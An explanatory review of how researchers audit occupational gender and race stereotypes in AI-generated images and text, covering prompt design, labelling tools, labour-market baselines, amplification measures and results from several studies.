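# Occupational Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images and Text, and the Social Value Models Assign to Jobs

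## What is an occupational stereotype, and what would count as amplifying it?

Generative AI models produce text, pictures or video on request, and many of those requests involve people at work. Someone who types "a doctor" into an image generator has specified only a job, but a realistic picture of a doctor has to show a person with a face, an apparent age, an apparent gender and a skin colour. The model fills in these details, and researchers study them by repeating the request many times and counting how often each one appears.

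OpenAI has run this test on its own products, and its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports results for prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", each repeated 20 times. When the prompt asked for one person, 79% of the people drawn by GPT-4o's built-in image generator were perceived as male, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI system. These percentages depend on how a human or software labeller reads the picture, since a generated person has no identity of their own.

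For more than half of the prompts, all 20 GPT-4o pictures showed the same gender. If the model had drawn about four men for every woman whatever the prompt, this would have happened for fewer than one prompt in a hundred. The model therefore tended to draw the same gender each time it was given a particular prompt, usually men. OpenAI's equivalent documents for two later generators, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), contain no figures on who appears in the pictures.

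### How a prompt becomes a worker

A text-to-image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the prompt at each step, until a picture is left. GPT-4o's generator is autoregressive, which means it builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already there. OpenAI declined to tell reporters which method Images 2.0 uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. With both methods, chance plays a part, so one prompt can give many different pictures, and the training material makes some of them much more likely than others. Testing whether a model stereotypes surgeons therefore takes many pictures from the same prompt, such as a hundred, because a single picture of a male surgeon could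 be due to chance.

Similarly, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats. After "The receptionist put down the phone and sighed. Then", it might continue with "she" or "he". The probability of each depends on the training text and on post-training, the later stages in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

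Text, though, can leave a worker's gender unstated. Douglas Guilbeault, a Stanford researcher interviewed in *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes* (Reese, 2024), notes that words like "nurse" and "soldier" carry no gender, while anyone making an image of a worker has to choose one. A story can call its character "the receptionist" throughout, but if the user asks for a name or a biography, the text will usually indicate a gender too.

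Language models and image models often work in sequence. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) shows an example in which a user asked ChatGPT for "A portrait of a veterinarian", a language model wrote several more detailed scene descriptions, and DALL·E 3 then drew them. OpenAI adjusted the instructions for the rewriting step so that the vets would vary more. The "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 also expands a basic prompt before drawing starts. The vet's gender may therefore come from a sentence the user never sees, and an audit of the finished pictures alone can't show whether the language model or the image model introduced it.

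OpenAI's 2023 card describes DALL·E 3's default people as disproportionately white, female and young, while its 2025 addendum reports that the same system drew 86% men. Different prompts or different versions of the rewriting step probably explain the difference, but neither document addresses it. A percentage of men or women is hard to interpret without the list of prompts used to produce it.

### Reproducing an imbalance and amplifying it

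*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) defines a stereotype as a belief that the members of a group generally share some trait or behaviour. An occupational stereotype is a shared belief about what kind of person does a job ("nurses are women") or what the people who do it are like ("nurses are caring").

A stereotype can be accurate under this definition. When Kay and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations, the answers tracked official statistics fairly well, with the real figures accounting for about 72% of the variation in the guesses. A stereotype can also be flattering or neutral. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds of generalisation. So a complaint that a model's pictures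 are stereotyped may be correct even if the pictures match the workforce.

That complaint tends to cover three different claims. The first is that the model reproduces a real imbalance. The second is that it amplifies the imbalance, making its output more skewed than reality in the same direction. People also sometimes mean that the model misjudges how much people esteem a job, which doesn't directly concern who does the job.

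Distinguishing reproduction from amplification requires a labour-market baseline, which is a group's real share of the workers in an occupation. This figure usually comes from official statistics, such as those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Suppose 75% of workers in a job are men. A model that draws men in 75 of 100 pictures reproduces the imbalance, one that draws them in 90 amplifies it, and one that draws them in 60 understates it. Some people would welcome the understatement, while others would call it inaccurate.

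Across many jobs, a model can depart from the baseline in two quite different patterns. It may over-represent one group everywhere, whatever the stereotype of each job, which is a uniform shift. Or it may widen the differences between jobs, making male-dominated jobs more male and female-dominated jobs more female, which is an exaggerated contrast. Some invented numbers show how they come apart:

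| Women among real workers | Women drawn: faithful reproduction | Women drawn: uniform shift towards men | Women drawn: exaggerated contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 90% |

In the top row, the two distortions have the same effect, so a study of only engineers, pilots and surgeons could find plenty of amplification without showing which distortion was present. The bottom row distinguishes them, because a uniform shift towards men makes the pictures of a female-dominated job less lopsided than the job really is.

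Any claim of amplification also has to name its baseline. A group's share of an occupation differs between countries and changes over time, yet people all over the world use the same few models. OpenAI concedes that its choices may not match the population of any particular region, and says its data don't point to one "correct" balance. One of its measures, an entropy score, is highest when every group appears equally often. A model that drew construction workers in their true proportions would look badly skewed by that measure. Somebody might choose equal representation as a target for a model, but it doesn't describe the workforce, so a distance from 50% doesn't show amplification.

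### Two studies from before image generators

Kay and colleagues tested for both patterns in image search. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 occupations, had three online workers label the people in every picture, and compared the results with BLS figures. Only 45 occupations remained after they cleaned the data. Searches for "baker" returned people with the surname Baker, searches for "dishwasher" returned machines, and pictures of hairdressers tended to include a client. Many firefighters were dark silhouettes, but some labellers still marked them as male.

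The evidence for a uniform shift was fairly clear. For an occupation with 50% women, the fitted model predicts about 45% women in the search results (95% confidence interval roughly 39% to 48%). The evidence for exaggerated contrast was weaker. A curve that pushes lopsided occupations further towards the extremes fitted the data better than one that doesn't, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Together, the two effects over-represented men in male-dominated occupations but roughly cancelled out in female-dominated ones, where the gender proportions in the results were about right.

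The share of women in the search results was only part of the problem. Raters thought people looked slightly more professional when their gender matched the majority in the job, though Kay and colleagues warn that the raters' own stereotypes may have influenced these scores. Many of the women in the construction-worker results were sexualised caricatures. Participants also preferred stereotypical pictures when choosing one for a business presentation. In the last experiment, people estimated the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, looked at search results with an altered gender balance, and estimated again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, which is a small effect from a single viewing.

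Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked at text. They studied a word embedding, which assigns each word a list of numbers, in this case 300, learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of writing. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, and subtracting one list from another captures relationships. In an embedding built from Google News articles,

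man − woman ≈ king − queen,

which is the sort of thing engineers wanted. But the same arithmetic also gave

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then measured where each occupation word fell between "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were near the "she" end, and maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain were near the "he" end. They also used the embedding to generate 150 analogies for the pair she–he and showed each to ten US crowd workers. In 29 cases, at least five of the ten called the analogy a gender stereotype.

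This is good evidence that an embedding absorbs stereotypes, but people sometimes cite it as evidence of more than that. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the embedding with crowd workers' opinions about what is stereotypical, not with labour-market data, so they did not test amplification in the sense used here. They illustrate amplification with a thought experiment in which two computer science students have web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. A search engine that relied on the embedding could rank John's page higher because male names are closer to computing terms, which would make Mary harder to find. This mechanism is plausible, but they did not observe it in a working search engine.

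They do observe that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". Writers tend to leave out what is expected, so text is an unreliable record of who does which job, even when every sentence in it is true. This matters for any model trained on text.

### Prestige and social value

The value people assign to a job is separate from who does it, and it has two parts. Occupational prestige is how much standing people say a job has, and occupational social value is how much they say it contributes to society. *Assessing Occupations Through Artificial Intelligence* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024) describes this as the difference between esteem and usefulness.

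Researchers measure both by asking people. For the best-known American ratings, from the General Social Survey, 1,001 people each rated 90 occupations (Hout, Smith and Marsden, 2015, *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*). Even here, researchers use the terms loosely. *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024), a longer paper by the team behind the esteem-and-usefulness definition, points out that people in this standard "prestige" survey actually rate occupations by social standing.

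The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much a job's prestige and its social value can differ. Care aides, clerks and cleaners were called essential workers, but Brookings' *Many essential workers are in low prestige jobs* found in the General Social Survey that such jobs ranked low in prestige, at least before the pandemic. Public praise didn't obviously change that. *The mythologisation of key workers*, a commentary based on newspaper coverage, argues that the workers' raised status was temporary. Research published on the LSE's blog found no observable change in what the British public thought different jobs should pay. Some respondents distinguished "real" key workers in health and care from delivery drivers and supermarket staff, who they thought hadn't earned the label.

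The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that some jobs contribute nothing to society or harm it. On that view, an occupation could have a good title and a good salary and still be useless. Gmyrek and colleagues call Graeber's definition informal and imprecise, and report that attempts to test his argument have produced mixed evidence. One study they cite found that workers with little autonomy and few chances to use their skills were more likely to think their own jobs were useless. That belief may reflect bad working conditions as much as any lack of contribution.

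For a language model that scores jobs, the benchmark is therefore a survey of people rather than labour statistics. A survey can show that a model rates cleaners higher than the public does, but not whether the model is wrong about cleaners.

Occupational stereotypes and the social value people assign to jobs are related. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research in which people gave more prestige to occupations that white men have traditionally filled. But a model that makes errors about one won't necessarily make errors about the other. For example, it could draw half its surgeons as women and still overrate how much the public admires surgeons.

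### What kind of harm is at stake

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard distinction between two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning or narrowing way, or fails to acknowledge that it exists. The paper explicitly counts language that misrepresents how groups are distributed in the population as a representational harm, so amplifying a stereotype is one too. For example, an image generator that draws nearly all its doctors as men does representational harm even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result.

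Researchers have often blurred representational and allocational harms. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four that proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers commonly studied stereotypes and justified the work by their supposed effect on résumé screening, without measuring that effect. Blodgett and colleagues argue for treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, because portrayals help keep social hierarchies in place.

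Corvi and colleagues separate what a system does from what its output does to the world, and define representational harm as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. In their view, this entrenchment happens as soon as a system produces the output, while effects on anyone's beliefs may come then or later. Harm therefore does not require amplification, and a model that drew engineers in exactly their real proportions could still do harm. This is a serious challenge to anyone who treats the labour market as the standard of fairness. The weakness of the account is that they count an output as harmful before anyone has checked whether viewers' beliefs changed.

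*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) adds a third harm, to people's aspirations. A system that keeps associating leadership with one group might narrow the ambitions of everyone else, even if it is never used to screen job applications.

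## How do audits compare generated workers with real ones?

For each job, an audit compares a group's share of the workers a model generates with the group's share of real workers in labour-market data. Both numbers depend on the researcher's choices, and a poor choice can make a model look distorted when it isn't, or hide a distortion it has.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) carried out a fairly typical audit. They picked 20 occupations, ten historically held mostly by men and ten mostly by women, and wrote five prompts for each, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon". They ran every prompt 20 times on each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download, which gave 100 pictures per job per version, or 8,000 in all. A program called DeepFace labelled the person in each picture as a man or a woman. For each job,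 Gupta and Brown then subtracted the official share of women among US workers from the share of women in the pictures.

An audit of a language model can follow the same steps, except that the researcher reads gender from pronouns and names instead of faces.

### Choosing jobs and wording prompts

The list of occupations limits what an audit can find. Gupta and Brown included some jobs with nearly equal numbers of men and women, because a general tendency to draw men should be easy to see there. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used all 575 occupations on the official US list. Even with a complete list, an average that counts each occupation once describes job titles rather than workers. It gives judges and nurses equal weight, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 57,000 judges and other judicial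 workers and 3.5 million registered nurses.

A neutral prompt must leave out gender and produce one clearly visible person. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied five hospital jobs in six downloadable image models. The prompt "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they used "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. They also added words requesting realistic photography, because five of 100 trial pictures made without them weren't photorealistic.

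They then put "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate", "neutral" or nothing before the word "portrait", and made 100 pictures for every combination. In some models this word changed the results a lot. FLUX.1-dev drew men in 67% of its surgeon pictures with "corporate" and in 5% with "beautiful". About 74% of American surgeons are men, so an auditor could find FLUX.1-dev close to the US workforce or heavily skewed towards women, depending on which of the two words they used. Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons whatever the adjective, and none of the six models drew any male nurses.

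These wordings aren't equally neutral, though. "Beautiful" describes how the person looks, and captions probably use it more often for women, so that result may reflect the adjective more than the job. To guard against this, audits often average results over several plain wordings. Girrbach and colleagues replaced "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague", and found only slight effects that balanced out.

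Gupta and Brown measured how much the share of men varied across their five wordings. The standard deviation averaged 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. Some of that is noise, because each wording had only 20 pictures per job. If a model draws men half the time for a job, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. Vandewiele and colleagues' 100 pictures per wording are a better test, and chance can't explain a difference between 5% and 67%.

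Changing the language of the prompt can matter too. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tested five models in nine languages and generated more than 1.8 million pictures. Translation makes neutrality difficult. The English word "doctor" has no gender, but German has "Doktor", which is masculine and also serves as the general form, and "Doktorin", which is feminine. So they wrote several kinds of prompt:

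- direct prompts, which use the job title in its general form;
- indirect prompts, which describe the work (for an accountant, someone who manages other people's finances);
- feminine prompts, in languages that have feminine job titles;
- "gender star" prompts in German, which join both forms into one word, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer.

Gender imbalances appeared in all nine languages, including Korean and Chinese, which have no grammatical gender. Their size varied between languages, but the variation did not follow grammatical gender. French and Spanish both mark gender on job titles, yet switching a model called MultiFusion from French to Spanish made the imbalance substantially larger. Indirect prompts reduced the imbalance on average but did not remove it, and they produced fewer pictures with a visible face. The German gender star sometimes turned a male figure into a female one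 but rarely did the reverse, possibly because the model splits the word into pieces and one of them is the feminine ending.

In a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Rinner (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying that language structures have a considerable influence on bias. The study supports this if "structures" means the wording of a prompt, but it doesn't support the idea that languages with more grammatical gender produce more biased pictures.

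Friedrich and colleagues also show why a low bias score can be misleading. When they used languages that a model had not learned, the split between men and women was nearly even, but many of the pictures had little to do with the prompt. The bias score was low because the model had failed to interpret the job title. An audit therefore needs to check that the pictures show the right job.

Refusals can also distort the totals. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 75 prompts to each of 13 commercial systems, and Amazon's Titan Image Generator v2 refused nine of them, mostly ones about authority figures. Men made up 48.5% of the people it drew. If all nine missing pictures had shown men, the figure would have been 55%.

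### Reading gender and race from a picture

Most researchers use software to label thousands of pictures. Some programs are face classifiers, which were trained on photographs of real people and may be less accurate on synthetic faces. Others are general models that can answer questions about a picture.

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven labelling programs on 6,000 generated pictures that two people had labelled by hand. The human labellers couldn't assign a gender in about 12% of cases, for example because the picture showed several people, nobody, or someone from behind.

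Software may label such pictures anyway. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace on a setting that makes it return "man" or "woman" even when it can't find a face, so their statement that it detected a face in every picture is weak evidence that every picture had one. Other programs discard too many pictures. One of the seven, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP that keeps only its most confident labels, threw out 81% of the usable pictures. It overstated one image model's gender imbalance by 27%, enough to change the ranking of the models.

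The programs also made more mistakes with women than with men. FairFace, one of the most reliable overall, labelled 98.7% of men correctly but only 88.3% of women. If p is the true share of women in a set of pictures, the share that FairFace reports is

reported share = 0.883 × p + 0.013 × (1 − p)

because it recognises 88.3% of the women and mistakes 1.3% of the men for women. When half the pictures show women, it reports 45%. When 90% show women, it reports 80%. The error is therefore largest in the jobs where a model draws mostly women. A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the formula to recover p, but rates from one set of pictures may not apply to another.

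The accuracy of face classifiers depends heavily on the test. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FairFace was right about gender more than 99% of the time and about race 95–96% of the time, compared with 93% for gender and 88% for race with DeepFace. But the prompts in that test named the group, as in "a group of three Black women", and such prompts probably produce images of people whose gender and race are easy to identify. The accuracy figures also depend on the model having followed the prompt.

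Researchers often check their labels on a small sample. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that one of its two authors looked at 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 87% to 99%. Girrbach and colleagues' labeller got 228 of 229 pictures right, but these pictures came from a collection separate from the study. Contreras had a person check 140 of the study's own pictures, and the person agreed with the software on 135.

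Gupta and Brown argue that labelling errors would have to be implausibly large, and all in the same direction, to explain why about three quarters of their pictures show men. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes a similar argument about race: FairFace would have to mistake a large proportion of non-White synthetic faces for White ones. This reasoning works well for a large overall imbalance, but less well for a ten-point gap in one job or a comparison between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, where unequal error rates matter most.

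Human labellers are imperfect too. Vandewiele and colleagues labelled all 15,000 of their pictures themselves, and surgical masks and caps partly hid some of the faces. A labeller who can see that the picture shows a surgeon may fall back on the stereotype when the face is unclear. Girrbach and colleagues, who used software to label their pictures, reduced this risk by cutting each person out of the background first, although a uniform would still be visible.

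### Matching a job title to a real occupation

The next step is to find the real share, but job titles in prompts often don't match official categories. "Cleaner", for example, could refer to either of two categories in official US statistics. In the figures Gupta and Brown used, janitors and building cleaners were about 29% women, while maids and housekeeping cleaners were about 89% women. If a model drew women in half of its pictures of cleaners, it would over-represent them by 21 percentage points compared with the first category and under-represent them by 39 compared with the second.

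Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% women, which they warn readers to treat with caution. The choice of baseline changes only the size of the gap in their results, because no version of Stable Diffusion drew more than 20% of its cleaners as women. But the average isn't stable. Weighting the two shares in the Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2025, 36.2% and 86.4%, by the number of workers gives about 55%. An average also doesn't identify which kind of cleaner the model drew. Checking whether the pictures show hotel bedrooms or office corridors would help, as would using "janitor" and "hotel housekeeper" as separate prompts.

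Other job titles are also hard to match to a single figure. "Scientist" covers physicists, who are about 20% women according to Gupta and Brown, and psychologists, who are about 75% women. In the 2025 table, women are 52% of teachers in colleges and universities and 97% of those in preschools and kindergartens, so the right figure for "teacher" depends on the age of the pupils in the picture. "Babysitter" has no category, so Gupta and Brown used the figure for childcare workers.

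Starting from the official categories avoids some of these choices but creates another problem. Girrbach and colleagues had a language model shorten each category into a natural job title. In the examples they gave it, "Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing" and "Sales and related workers, all other" both became "sales representative". A prompt using that one title then has two baselines, and the pictures can't match both unless the two categories have the same share of women.

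The official figures also have limits. Girrbach and colleagues could find the share of women for only 365 of their 575 occupations. The 2025 table gives no percentages for many small occupations, including floral designers and physicists. When figures for small occupations are available, they can differ between sources. Gupta and Brown give the share of women among judges as 34%, while the 2025 table gives 50.5% for judges, magistrates and other judicial workers. The broader category may explain part of the difference, and so may sampling error, because the figures come from a household survey that includes few judges.

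Race is harder to match than gender because DeepFace and the official table use different categories. DeepFace puts each face into one of six groups: White, Black, Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern or Latino Hispanic. The official table has columns for White, Black and Asian workers, plus a Hispanic column that overlaps with them because Hispanic people may be of any race. It lists maids and housekeeping cleaners as 74.7% White and 49.8% Hispanic, which adds up to more than 100%.

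### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the gap in percentage points:

gap = share in the pictures − real share

When the gap compares shares of women, a negative number means that the model draws too few women. Girrbach and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number in their results means too few women.

Because chance affects every set of pictures, a gap needs a margin of error. With n independent pictures and a share of p, the usual 95% margin is

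± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 points either way with 100 pictures and 22 points with 20. FLUX's "corporate" surgeons were 33% women, against about 26% of real American surgeons. That 7-point gap is within the margin of about 9 points, so the pictures are consistent with the real share. Contreras made only one picture per prompt with each system, which can show how a system depicts a group of 25 jobs but not any single job.

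This margin covers only the exact prompts in the audit. An estimate of how a model draws surgeons in general also has to allow for other wordings. If the share varies between five wordings with a standard deviation of 12 points, which is about the average for two of Gupta and Brown's four versions, the margin grows from 9.8 points to about 15. Adding new wordings would reduce it more than making more pictures from the same five prompts.

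Percentage points also hide some large differences. Women are about 4% of US construction labourers, so a model that never draws a woman in that job has a gap of only −4 points. In a job that is half women, a gap of −4 would hardly matter. Odds are better for such comparisons. The odds for a share p are p / (1 − p), so a 20% share has odds of 0.25, or one woman for every four men, and an 80% share has odds of 4. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that number:

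logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. A researcher can plot the jobs on this scale and fit a straight line through them:

logit(model share) = a + b × logit(real share)

A model that reproduces the workforce exactly has a = 0 and b = 1. The uniform shift is measured by a, and when the shares are of women, a negative a means a shift towards men. If b is above 1, the model exaggerates the differences between jobs, and if b is below 1, it flattens them.

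Two invented models show the difference. Model A has exaggerated contrast and no shift, and Model B has a shift towards men and no exaggerated contrast:

| Women among real workers | Model A (a = 0, b = 2) | Gap | Model B (a = −1.39, b = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | −14 | 6% | −14 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20% | −30 |
| 80% | 94% | +14 | 50% | −30 |

Setting b to 2 squares the odds, so in the job with 20% women they fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, a share of about 6%. Setting a to −1.39 divides the odds by four in every job, which also gives 0.0625 in this one. Because the two models draw the same share of women in that job, auditors can't distinguish them by checking only male-dominated jobs.

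Adding jobs with even fewer women wouldn't help much. In a job with 5% women, Model A would draw women 0.3% of the time and Model B 1.3%, and 100 pictures are too few to tell those rates apart. The audit needs jobs where at least half the workers are women.

Those are also the jobs where labelling errors distort the results most. Suppose a researcher uses FairFace, with the error rates given earlier, to label Model A's pictures. In the job where Model A draws 94% women, FairFace labels 83% of the people as women, barely above the real 80%. In the job where it draws 6%, FairFace still labels about 6% as women. The exaggeration almost disappears from the female-dominated job but remains in the male-dominated one, so Model A appears to have a shift towards men. Errors in matching job titles can make some of the real shares wrong, which tends to make the fitted b too low and can hide exaggerated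 contrast.

The logit is infinite for jobs with no men or no women in the pictures, such as nursing in the hospital study. Logistic regression avoids this problem by fitting the line to the counts of pictures instead of the percentages. Another solution is to add half a picture to each count, but the result then depends on the sample size. No men in 20 pictures becomes about 2% men, while no men in 100 becomes about 0.5%.

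Gupta and Brown report gaps for each job and don't fit a line. Girrbach and colleagues also report gaps, and they count the jobs in which the majority gender's share is higher in the pictures than in the workforce. That count is easy to understand, but a one-point difference counts the same as a 40-point difference.

### Which baseline fits which question

So far, the real share has meant the share in one country's workforce. Researchers use at least five different baselines, and each suits a different question:

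| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| National workforce | Does the model make this job look more male or female than it is in this country? |
| World workforce | Does it do so when workers in all countries count? |
| Training data | Did the model add to the imbalance in the material it learned from? |
| Public belief | Do the pictures differ from what people already think? |
| Equal shares | How far are the pictures from showing every group equally often? |

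The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. The systems in Contreras's audit drew men in 93.0% of pictures for stereotypically male jobs. Men's average real share of those jobs was 81.1% in the US and 84.5% worldwide. The gap is therefore about 12 points against the US share, 8.5 against the worldwide share, and 43 against an equal split between men and women.

Worldwide figures are hard to obtain, and these are not very reliable. Contreras asked four language models to look up the share of men in each job and took the median of their answers, which included an average of 2.4 worldwide estimates per job. The answers mostly agreed, but the models may have relied on the same web pages. Although the US and world averages are close, the figures could still differ widely for particular jobs or countries.

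Comparing results with an even gender split requires no labour statistics, which is convenient for a study in nine languages. Friedrich and colleagues measured how far each prompt's results were from an even split and averaged the distances. They say that no single reference distribution is correct, and they chose an even split because people all over the world use the same models. But their score is the same whether a job is 10% or 90% women. Like OpenAI's entropy score, it can't show amplification relative to any workforce, although the press release says that the models "amplify" gender biases.

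Scores of this kind also need a correction for chance. Lyu and colleagues' score runs from 0, for an even split on every prompt, to 1, for a single gender on every prompt. They made 20 pictures per prompt, and a model with no gender preference would rarely split 20 pictures exactly evenly, so it would score about 0.18 instead of 0. To account for this, Friedrich and colleagues include the score expected by chance in their charts.

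Training data is the right baseline for finding out whether the model itself made an imbalance worse. A model could exaggerate an imbalance in the workforce and still match its training pictures, if those pictures already exaggerated it. To use this baseline, researchers need access to the training data, which companies often keep private, and have to label the people in it with the same fallible tools they use on generated images.

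Measuring public belief requires a survey like the one in which Kay and colleagues asked Americans to guess the share of women in various occupations. If people think that 10% of the workers in a job are women and the real figure is 25%, a model that draws women as 10% of the workers confirms their belief but understates the real share.

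## Do image and video generators exaggerate who does which job?

Nearly every audit finds that image generators draw too few women in jobs done mostly by men. Results conflict for jobs done mostly by women. Some models draw almost no male nurses, which exaggerates a real gender difference between jobs, while others draw too many men in every occupation, including nursing. Researchers tend to describe both results as amplified stereotypes, so readers often have to do some arithmetic to tell which distortion a model has.

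### The first audits

Most of the early evidence dates from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues, in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, showed that Stable Diffusion produced racial, gender and class stereotypes even when simple prompts mentioned none of these. Luccioni and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, tested several models on about 150 occupations and found that the images showed mostly men and mostly white people. Bloomberg journalists generated more than 5,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion. Women made up only 3% of the judges in those pictures, compared with about 34% of US judges, according to Neodata Group's *The Stereotypes Hiding in AI-Generated Media*.

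*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared generated images of 43 occupations with US labour statistics. DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the real share of women in eight occupations, and the first version of Stable Diffusion did so in seven. When the prompt was just a person, DALL-E 2 drew men 70% of the time, while Stable Diffusion drew women 66% of the time. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or programmers. Stable Diffusion drew almost no men as nurses or housekeepers, but it also drew too many women as pilots and police officers, which no stereotype would predict. DALL-E 2 drew no Black workers in 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none in 37%.

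### Male-dominated and female-dominated jobs

The largest audit since then, by Girrbach and colleagues, covers about 2.3 million usable pictures from five downloadable models. Two of the models are versions of Flux, made by the German company Black Forest Labs, and three are versions of Stable Diffusion. Most of the pictures show hobbies, places and objects, but about 540,000 show occupations, or roughly 190 per job from each model.

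Girrbach and colleagues give their count of jobs with an enlarged majority as percentages of all 365 jobs that have an official US figure. Dividing by the number of male-majority or female-majority jobs instead makes the results easier to read:

| Model | Male-majority jobs drawn as more male than they are | Female-majority jobs drawn as more female than they are |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
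| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

A model that only shifted every job equally towards men would score close to 100% in the first column and close to 0% in the second. One that only exaggerated the contrast between male- and female-majority jobs would score close to 100% in both. All five models fall between these extremes, with the Flux models nearer to exaggerated contrast and the two Medium models nearer to a uniform shift. Girrbach and colleagues write that the Stable Diffusion models reduced the imbalance in female-majority jobs more often than they amplified it. Their figures show this for the two Medium models but not for 3.5 Large.

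"Reduced" also overstates the improvement in some of these cases. If a job is 60% women and a model draws women in 5% of its pictures, the job counts as reduced bias because the majority group's share has fallen. The second column therefore includes both milder versions of the stereotype and complete reversals, without distinguishing them.

The extreme cases are clearer. Women made up between 0% and 1% of the people drawn as installers, construction workers and woodworkers, but about 96% of those drawn in nursing jobs, 90% in veterinary jobs and 86% in care jobs. About 87% of registered nurses in the US are women, so the images exaggerated a majority that was already large.

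About 40% of American dentists are women, but three of the five models drew dentists mostly as women. This may be because more than 90% of dental hygienists and dental assistants are women, and the models don't distinguish much between the people who work in a dental office.

The five models largely agreed on which jobs are the most female and which the most male. Contreras found more variety in 13 commercial systems from eight companies, and the individual systems are more informative than the average:

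| | Male-stereotyped jobs | Jobs with no strong stereotype | Female-stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men among US workers | 81.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% |
| Men drawn, all 13 systems | 93.0% | 68.3% | 22.5% |
| Men drawn, Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| Men drawn, Runway's Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Men drawn, Amazon's Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 37.5% |

Taken together, the systems drew a higher proportion of men in all three groups of jobs than really work in them. According to the text of Contreras's paper, the proportion was too low in female-stereotyped jobs, but the paper's percentages show that it was about five points too high. That difference was not statistically significant, while the 12-point difference in male-stereotyped jobs was, so the paper demonstrates amplification only in male-stereotyped jobs.

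The shift toward men isn't quite uniform, though. Measured in odds, men are over-represented by a factor of about 3.1 in male-stereotyped jobs, 2.2 in the middle group and 1.4 in female-stereotyped jobs. A uniform shift would give the same factor in all three groups. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the generators also exaggerate the contrast between jobs to some extent.

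The systems also distort in different ways, which the average doesn't show. Recraft V3 drew a man in 24 of its 25 pictures of jobs with no strong stereotype, so its main fault is a male default. Gen-4 has no such default, and its overall share of men, 46.7%, was the smallest of any system. But it drew men in almost every male-stereotyped job and women in almost every female-stereotyped one, and by Contreras's measure it exaggerated the real imbalances more than any other system. A developer who checked only the overall share would miss this. Nova Canvas reduced the gender differences between jobs.

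With 25 pictures per group, a single system's percentage can be off by as much as 20 points. Gen-4's 4% is one man in 25 pictures, compared with about four if the pictures matched the real workforce. The 13 systems are also probably not independent tests, since Imagen 4 and Imagen 4 Ultra have identical percentages in all three groups, and so do the two FLUX1.1 systems.

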